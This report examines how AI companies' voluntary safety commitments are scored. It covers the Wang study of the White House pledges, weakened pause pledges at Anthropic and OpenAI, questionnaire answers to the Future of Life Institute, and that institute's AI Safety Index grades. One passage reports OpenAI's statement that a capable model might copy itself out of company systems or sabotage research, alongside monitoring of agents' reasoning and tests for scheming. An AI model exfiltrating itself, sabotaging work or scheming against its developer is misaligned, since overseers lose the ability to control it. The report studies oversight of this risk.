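The study by Wang and colleagues is the most complete published attempt to carry out every step for one set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to them in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were three pages long and did not specify what would count as keeping them.

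Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the White House's wording for each. A company received one point for an item if its public documents showed that it had done what the item described, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements. They used evidence up to 31 December 2024.

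The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did much better on some commitments than on others:

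| Commitment | Items | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | 14 companies |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% | Anthropic |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Google |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Having testers attack models to find faults | 3 | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
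| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | None, or Palantir |

The last row has two answers because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. In their text, Wang and colleagues list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero for securing model weights, which gives an average of 17% across companies. In their detailed results, Palantir has full marks on all three items about securing model weights, which raises the average to 23%. These items also account for the difference between Palantir's overall scores of 36.7% in the text and 47% in the detailed results. The error changes the average overall score for all companies by less than one percentage point.

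The highest average is inflated because half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks because the commitment did not apply to them. The other eight companies still averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other commitment, even though one of them, Apple, scored zero.

All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they already had commercial reasons to do. None received the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. OpenAI had the highest score but missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

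A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but it does not show that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and they may have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met every item on model weights, so others could probably disclose more without making theft easier. That seems right for general facts, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, but less so for details of how the programme works.

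Wang and colleagues took evidence only from the companies and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This treated companies consistently, since each one controlled the evidence about itself, but it also excluded much of the evidence that might have counted against them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms also prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could earn the point for a constructive step even if it did something else that contradicted the aim.

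The researchers did not accept every claim a company made. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers required it to share something beyond what was already public. Salesforce received no point for its bug bounty programme because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside what it has done about them. The page makes Anthropic's interpretation easy to check, though it is still the company's own account.

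The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Forum membership largely decided who received one of the 30 points, but that point is worth only about three percentage points, so it explains little of the gap of almost 34. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the earlier group's business better. If so, the scores measure what companies do without showing how much of it results from their commitments.

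The weighting also affects the results slightly. Public reporting is worth seven of the 30 points, and rewarding outsiders is worth only two. If every commitment counts equally, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google for third place.

### How the promise to pause changed

Promises to pause are harder to check than the White House commitments, and the successive versions of Anthropic's promise show why a collector has to record the condition as well as the promised action. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic tied its safeguards to a series of AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety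 promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires" it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. A collector searching for "we will pause" might have missed this, because Anthropic presented the pause as a consequence of the system.

Version 2.2, from May 2025, was more explicit. METR excerpts the steps Anthropic would take if a model needed the third level of safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them immediately. It would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also monitor models still in training, and if one was at least as capable as the model in question, it would "pause training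 until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". None of these steps depended on what competitors did.

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, they mostly do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix covers three situations:

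- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
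- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix includes no promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. That is when a pause would set Anthropic back most, and when an unconditional promise would have mattered most. Anthropic still writes "we will delay", so a collector who recorded only the verb would have found almost no change.

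Anthropic's stated reason is that one company cannot control the overall risk. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

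Anthropic and three of its competitors have weakened their pause pledges. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Axios notes that several of the seven reviewers are known for serious concerns about advanced AI, which may affect how harshly they judge the new policy. But anyone can confirm the change itself by reading the two versions of the policy.

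People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, argued that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong forum replied to Karnofsky's post that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a "massive" change. Karnofsky is right that the old promise was never irrevocable. But Anthropic would previously have had to change a public document before going ahead without the safeguards. It can now go ahead if it judges that a competitor is close, and outsiders may find out only later, if at all.

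Anthropic has since adjusted the wording. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and said this had also been true under version 3.0 and was only a clarification. By version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) included the statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover. This signals more willingness to pause than saying nothing would, but Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking the commitment.

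Anthropic has also redefined "highly capable" twice, a less obvious change that may matter more because the first two situations in the appendix apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, the term meant roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in pace and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. The second test would not be met if AI doubled the pace but other factors offset the increase. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each redefinition changed when Anthropic would have to delay, and a tracker that covered only the appendix would have missed it.

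OpenAI made a different part of its policy depend on competitors. OpenAI (2023) introduced the first Preparedness Framework that December as a "living document" for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed in April 2025. As excerpted by METR, it instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" of models that reach the Critical threshold, the higher of its two thresholds, until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard. But OpenAI wrote that it may "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* presents this provision as new.

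"May" usually weakens what a company owes under a safety promise, but in this clause it gives OpenAI permission to lower its own requirements. Anthropic's promise to delay stops applying when the company has no clear lead and cannot show that its rivals are safe. OpenAI's requirements, by contrast, stay in force until a rival releases something dangerous, and OpenAI may then loosen them.

Critics also found weaknesses besides the competitor clause. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the second version "clearly better" than the first, partly because OpenAI now gave prominence to the risk that a model used inside the company might pursue aims of its own. But OpenAI generally did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, and the reviewer concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

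In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) stated that the company "cannot rule out" that a forthcoming model, Astra, had critical abilities in cybersecurity. An outsider could not have determined that day whether the halting clause required OpenAI to halt. The clause applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out for Astra. The outsider would also have had to know whether OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards.

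While companies were weakening their written pledges, some of their leaders publicly supported slowing down together. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most capable AI within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All three made their support conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

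These statements fit the reasoning behind Anthropic's new policy. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested earlier in the year that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. A collector should record such statements as support for an agreement that others would have to create, because none of them obliges a company to do anything now.

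### Missing change logs and vague promises

Anthropic documents its policy changes better than many companies, but its records still have a gap. It published marked-up copies showing every edit alongside versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but lists none for version 3.0, by far the largest change. In the policy's change log, Anthropic calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers elsewhere for a summary. Someone who read only the log would learn that Anthropic narrowed the definition of an insider threat in May 2025, but not that it made its promise to pause conditional in February 2026.

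Undated edits can also obscure whether a company broke a promise. Suppose a company promises that outsiders will test every model, then releases one without such a test in March. In June, a collector finds that the promise now applies only "where feasible". If nobody saved the page between the original promise and the release, the collector cannot tell whether the company broke its promise or changed it beforehand. Saving copies frequently narrows the date of an edit to within a few days, but only for pages that someone thought to save in advance.

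Vague commitments can't be scored reliably, even when every version has been saved. Wang and colleagues note that "protecting children" could mean stopping a model from generating abusive images or supervising how young children use chatbots. They gave points for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, but questioned whether commitments this broad mean anything. A stricter team could have withheld most of those points with equal justification. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, and that companies report publicly on each commitment, perhaps within six months. In the meantime, companies' answers to raters' questionnaires can fill some of the gaps.

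### Comparing Chinese and Western companies

The method was designed around voluntary pledges, which suits Western companies better than Chinese ones. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published no safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026. The institute wrote that the three companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership. Its reviewers especially criticized the "complete passivity" of companies that deferred entirely to government guidance on the extreme risks of future AI.

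The reviewers' argument is reasonable for risks that no regulator has addressed yet, since a company that waits for instructions will do nothing about them. When the law covers a risk, though, a legal duty is usually worth more than a pledge that the company can rewrite. A rater who counts only pledges would give a company no credit for obeying a strict law, even though promising the same thing voluntarily would earn full credit.

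Recording Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all as "no framework" hides a difference between them. Z.ai promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, but Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, so they have not broken a promise by lacking one.

Adding Chinese law to the record would only partly help. A collector would have to read the regulations and work out which of the dangers in Western frameworks they address. Even then, rules that apply to every developer in China cannot be used to tell which developers are more careful. That requires evidence of what each company does. The Future of Life Institute found some, crediting Z.ai with meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and some protection against threats from models used inside the company, and Alibaba Cloud with a two-layered approach in which its Qwen team and its security team both work on safety.

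The contrast with Western companies is also shrinking. METR notes that California now requires large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A record of commitments therefore needs to list separately, for both Western and Chinese companies, what the law requires, what the company has promised beyond that, and what it has done.

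## What company questionnaires add

Some safety practices barely appear in public documents, so raters have to ask companies about them. Companies often keep their full rules on whistleblowing (how employees can report wrongdoing, and what protects them if they do) in internal policies. They rarely publish their contracts with the outside groups that test their models, or say whether their own staff were using a model while those groups were still testing it.

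The Future of Life Institute emailed companies a written questionnaire for the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index on 20 April 2026, a little over six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Most questions are multiple choice with room for comments, and companies can skip any they find difficult or inconvenient. The institute asks them not to include confidential information, because it publishes every response in full after the grading. Companies therefore know that competitors and journalists can read their answers, which gives them a reason to avoid both false claims and embarrassing admissions.

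### Thirty-five questions in four parts

| Part | Questions | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policies | 16 | Can investigators act on a report without management's approval? |
| External testing before release | 7 | How much technical access did outside testers get? |
| Use inside the company | 3 | Did outside testing finish before or after many teams had started using the model? |
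| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 9 | Did the company release the same version of the model that it had tested? |

The questionnaire has 35 questions, not counting a final box for comments. The institute gives that total in its methodology but gives 34 in its instructions to companies, and the figures on the contents page also add up to 34. The part on external testing has seven questions, but the number in its heading is six, probably because the institute added a question for 2026 and forgot to update the heading.

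That question asks companies to describe their relationship with each outside tester, including any financial or governance ties and whether the tester depends on them commercially. A tester that relies on a developer for much of its income may hesitate to report bad results.

The whistleblowing questions are the most detailed. One is whether the company promises to acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90, and whether employees may go to a regulator if it misses those deadlines. Others cover former employees, contractors and people who help a whistleblower.

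The external testing questions apply only to each company's most capable public model. OpenAI answered for GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Anthropic referred to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The questions therefore didn't cover Mythos, a stronger model Anthropic had not released to the public. Outsiders usually know least about unreleased models, so the institute would learn more by asking about those too.

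### Who answered

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) reports that three of the seven rated companies answered its survey in July 2025. Five of eight answered for the December edition, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine in 2026.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
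| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

xAI had answered every time since the first edition in 2024, and stopped in 2026. In the institute's announcement of the December results, Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, wrote that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". This can only mean that the number was new, since OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had all answered in July.

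A company can count as having responded even if it answered little. In 2026, Google DeepMind and Z.ai ticked "No changes since last year" at the start of the whistleblowing section, which let them skip its other 15 questions. Only two companies, one of them OpenAI, answered the question on whether their contracts could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures but not reports to regulators, and that it used non-disparagement clauses, which bar people from criticising the company, only where the commitment was mutual.

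### What companies disclosed

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that outside safety tests were complete only after broad internal deployment, which the institute defines as many teams having access to the model for normal use. Some of the tests may have finished earlier. But OpenAI did not choose the questionnaire's intermediate answer, which was for companies that had at least completed outside tests of hacking ability, scheming (secretly working against the developer) and situational awareness (such as recognising a test) before broad internal deployment.

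In its next answer, OpenAI wrote that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods could plausibly succeed in copying itself out of the company's systems or sabotaging research, if it had a tendency to try. OpenAI also described a system that monitors what its internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning. This monitoring is useful, but the institute had asked what level of testing OpenAI requires before broad internal use, and OpenAI did not specify one. One of the institute's recommendations is that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use rather than after.

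The new question about testers' ties also added useful information. In reply to a question that defined independent testers as having no financial or governance ties to the company, OpenAI named eight organisations it had worked with on outside testing. When asked directly about those ties, it listed only three as having no financial ties: METR and the US and British governments' AI testing institutes. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it was short of capacity, so the two government institutes were the only groups that tested the model and that OpenAI declared free of financial ties.

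OpenAI said only that three others (Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) had no governance ties, and it did not classify Gray Swan or FAR.AI. It added that it gives testers free credits to use its models if they need them, and that neither side considers this a financial incentive.

A test can still be useful when the tester has financial ties to the developer. Good testing takes skilled people weeks, and they need to be paid. Google DeepMind disclosed that it pays its outside testers for their time and said payment never depends on their conclusions. But testers know that if a developer dislikes their findings, it can hire someone else next time. Meta named eight outside testers and Anthropic named one, but neither company's published response includes an answer about such ties. Z.ai said it had not commissioned any independent testing before release.

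Companies also control much of what the public learns from these tests. OpenAI said that testers need its approval to publish pre-release results, but can publish freely about tests they run after release. METR has published pre-release findings and noted that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of testers' findings. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what appears in their system cards, so a rater who relies on those cards sees only what the developer chose to include about outside tests.

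Google DeepMind also disclosed that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and had not mentioned them in the summary model card. It still ticked the answer for companies that describe all such changes in their documentation, explaining that it had given more detail in its full report on an earlier model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. A reviewer who saw only the ticked box would have thought the company was more open about Gemini 3.1 Pro than it was.

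### Reports to the OECD and the UK government

Governments have also put questions to developers. The largest exercise came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023. According to Brookings, a think tank, the process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 recommended actions that include managing risks and reporting publicly. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy organisation, to find a way to monitor whether companies applied the code.

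The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries in the summer of 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, and launched the final version in February 2025. Organisations must report at least once a year and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD publishes the reports but does not grade them. It stresses that listing an organisation is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

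The OECD published the first 19 responses in April 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published that September, analyses 20 responses. The OECD later counted 25 from the first round. Respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecommunications companies, advisers and research institutions.

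When it announced the analysis, the OECD (2025) said many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as having testers attack their models. But these were the first reports, so there were no earlier ones to compare them with, and the evidence came from the organisations themselves. Participants also told the OECD that writing the reports had helped them coordinate internally.

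The reports are hard to compare. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the answers varied widely, partly because the reporting tool had so little structure. The Future of Life Institute's multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem, but they let a company see which answer looks best. An open-ended question at least requires a developer to describe its testing in its own words.

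The OECD presented a second version of the questionnaire on 2 June 2026. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it is now open to businesses that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, and the next analysis will use reports received by 1 September 2026. More than 50 companies have pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). Wider participation will show how ordinary businesses manage AI, but it will do little to help raters compare the few companies that train the most capable models.

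Before the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies under nine headings, such as testing models and protecting their weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published responses. The common headings made it easier to find what each company had written about a subject and to notice where it had written very little. A request from the government hosting the summit was also harder to ignore than an email from a non-profit. But the request was made only once, and the answers predate the Seoul commitments, so they are now mainly useful as a record of what companies claimed at the time.

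### Answers that nobody has checked

None of these exercises includes an independent check of the answers. An attestation may make a company more careful, but nobody compares its report with its internal records. Outsiders can confirm some answers to the Future of Life Institute more easily than others.

When asked about emergencies, for example, OpenAI wrote that it could quickly return to an earlier version of a model, and that it had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Anyone can confirm that rollback from public accounts. Z.ai ticked all five of the emergency measures listed, including a full drill in the past year, a duty roster that runs 24 hours a day, seven days a week, and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. These answers may be true, but outsiders can't check them. Z.ai has no published framework, so the institute probably relied heavily on these answers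 when it credited the company's incident response.

Even an honest answer about a policy may not describe what happens in practice. Meta said it had a comprehensive whistleblowing policy, open to all its staff but published only in summary. The institute considered the policy's quality reasonable but concluded that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A questionnaire about written rules would not have shown this, which is why the institute also uses press reports.

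Errors can also be introduced after a company replies. In the published responses, Google DeepMind's explanation of the late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro also appears word for word under OpenAI's name. This is almost certainly a copying error, since OpenAI does not make Gemini. As a result, readers can't see OpenAI's answer about whether it released the version it had tested.

### Silence, and credit for replying

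The five companies that answered the questionnaire in 2026 took the top five places in the index. They averaged 1.83 on the institute's scale, where 4.0 is an A, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't answer. Only xAI and Meta changed whether they answered between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh, while Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth.

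The grades don't show that answering the questionnaire led to higher scores. xAI also failed the current harms domain, where no answer could have changed its benchmark results, and Meta had published a more detailed safety framework. Companies with more to show probably have more reason to answer. But missing answers still distort the comparison, because reviewers know less about the companies that didn't respond.

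The institute also gives companies credit for replying, as one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if they weighted all ten indicators equally and graded a reply as an A and silence as an F, replying would raise the domain score by 0.4 points and the overall score, which averages six domains, by about 0.07. That is a small difference, but it is larger than the 0.01 by which Z.ai, which answered, beat Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

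Giving companies credit for replying arguably measures their cooperation with one campaigning organisation. A company might stay silent because it distrusts the institute or has too few policy staff, neither of which makes its models more dangerous. The scoring also involves some double counting, since a company earns credit for replying and can earn more elsewhere for what it says. The institute records only whether a company responded, so one that skipped most of the whistleblowing questions gets the same entry as one that answered them all.

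On the other hand, if companies got no credit for replying, a candid answer could lower a company's score more than silence would. OpenAI's admission about internal use gave reviewers a specific reason to mark it down, while Mistral said nothing and so gave them no such admission to criticise. The institute also publishes the answers, so anyone can hold a company to them later. xAI had answered every earlier survey, so its withdrawal leaves the public with less information, and it seems fair to count that against xAI in a domain about sharing information.

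On balance, companies deserve some credit for their questionnaire answers, depending on how many questions they answer and whether they supply documents that others can check. Hashim and colleagues reported that leading developers must hire external auditors by the end of 2026. These auditors may be able to confirm answers that lack such documents, if companies give them access to internal records and let them publish their findings.

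## Grades from an expert panel: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. It gives a panel of outside experts the companies' questionnaire answers and public evidence about them, and the experts grade each company. In the July 2026 edition, the latest as of early December 2026, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, and Mistral came last with an F.

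### What the panel reads and grades

For the July edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. For each indicator, they listed side by side what each company had done, with links to the sources. These evidence sheets take up about 85 pages.

In the row on biological and chemical weapons, for example, reviewers could read that Anthropic had asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to test whether Claude Opus 4.7 would give dangerous help. Meta had concluded that its model Muse Spark met the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards reduced the risk. xAI had run tests but not assigned its model a risk level. The cells for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only "Not mentioned".

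| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what they cover | Share of overall score per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, military use | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How a company identifies, analyses and treats risks | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling future AI, safety research | 4.2% |
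| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reports, lobbying | 1.7% |

The last column assumes that reviewers weight the indicators in a domain equally. In practice, they are free to choose other weights.

The institute says it chose the seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj are professors who work on machine learning in the United States and Canada. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, Yi Zeng is the dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Not every reviewer graded every domain.

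Reviewers gave each company one letter per domain, guided by a scale that describes absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A or every company could fail. This is the scale for Risk Assessment, slightly shortened:

| Grade | Quality of the assessment | Control of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive, state of the art, reproducible and independently reviewed | No serious potential for harm |
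| B | Robust and valid, with limited outside review | Serious harms well controlled |
| C | Partial and of uneven validity, with little outside input | Serious harms mostly controlled |
| D | Fragmented and weak, with no outside review | Serious harms poorly controlled |
| F | No credible assessment | Serious harm uncontrolled |

A company can fit several rows at once. One with excellent internal tests but no outside review would partly meet the descriptions for both an A and a D, and each reviewer has to decide which matters more. The last column is also hard to apply because none of the six indicators directly measures whether a company has harm under control. Mistral's F formally means that serious harm is uncontrolled, but the evidence shows only that Mistral published almost nothing about assessing such harm.

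### From letters to an overall score

The table gives the July 2026 grades beside the overall results from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
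| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
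| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The AFP story carried by NDTV mistakenly swaps DeepSeek and Z.ai, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

The scores use the American grade-point system, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts it. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores. If three reviewers give a company a B, a B- and a C+ in one domain, their average is (3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3) / 3 = 2.67. That number goes into the overall score, although readers see only a letter.

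Nobody can reproduce the overall scores from the published letters, because the institute dropped decimals when it converted domain averages into letters. For example, Anthropic's six letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66.

The institute seems to round letter grades down. Anthropic scored 2.66, which is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it got a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, only 0.02 short of a C+, and got a C. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would have a higher overall grade, and xAI and DeepSeek would pass with a D-. It probably rounds domain grades down too, since every company's overall score is higher than the average of its domain letter grades.

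A small change in score can therefore change a company's letter grade. In December 2025 OpenAI scored 2.31, just above the boundary for a C+. If three reviewers had graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B- instead of a B, the domain score would have fallen by 0.1 and the overall score by about 0.017, to 2.29, which is a C. By July OpenAI's score had fallen by 0.03 and its grade had dropped to a C, while Google DeepMind kept its C even though its score fell by more than twice as much.

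Z.ai ranks one place above Alibaba Cloud, even though Alibaba has the same grade in five domains and a better one in Governance. This is because the unpublished decimals behind the letter grades add up to slightly more for Z.ai. The gap is 0.01, too small to support any conclusion about which company is safer.

Weighting the domains equally also has some odd effects. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, raising one of the four Governance indicators from F to A would add one point to the domain score and about 0.17 to the overall score. Answering the questionnaire, one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, could add only 0.07 to the overall score. Three of the four Governance indicators concern whistleblowing, which would then make up an eighth of the index, three times as much as a company's strategy for controlling AI more capable than people. Probably no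 one would choose these weights deliberately. Reviewers can weight indicators differently within a domain, but each domain still counts for a sixth of the total.

Different domain weights would hardly change the top of the ranking, though. Anthropic's grade matches or beats OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's matches or beats Google DeepMind's. Meta's fourth place is less secure, because Z.ai and Alibaba both received higher grades in Current Harms.

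### Why companies got these grades

Reviewers gave the three leading companies the same grade for Risk Assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute, two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do AI research unaided or scheme against its developer. Google DeepMind published less detail. Meta had tested more than before but had not tested for manipulation, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including a lack of data on AI research ability.

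All three leaders scored no higher than C+, partly because of weaknesses they share with the rest of the industry. Hardly any company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. The panel also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In such a trial, some people get the model and others get only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how far each group gets with a dangerous task. Google DeepMind's evidence sheet does list preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial of this kind, but reviewers may have discounted them because they appeared in Google's report on an earlier model.

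In the Safety Frameworks category, Anthropic did best because its framework was the most detailed and provided for outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers repeatedly asked who had the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind has no clear decision-maker, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. Reviewers also objected that pause commitments had been weakened and that companies rarely express their thresholds in numbers. Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework but scored slightly above an F, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

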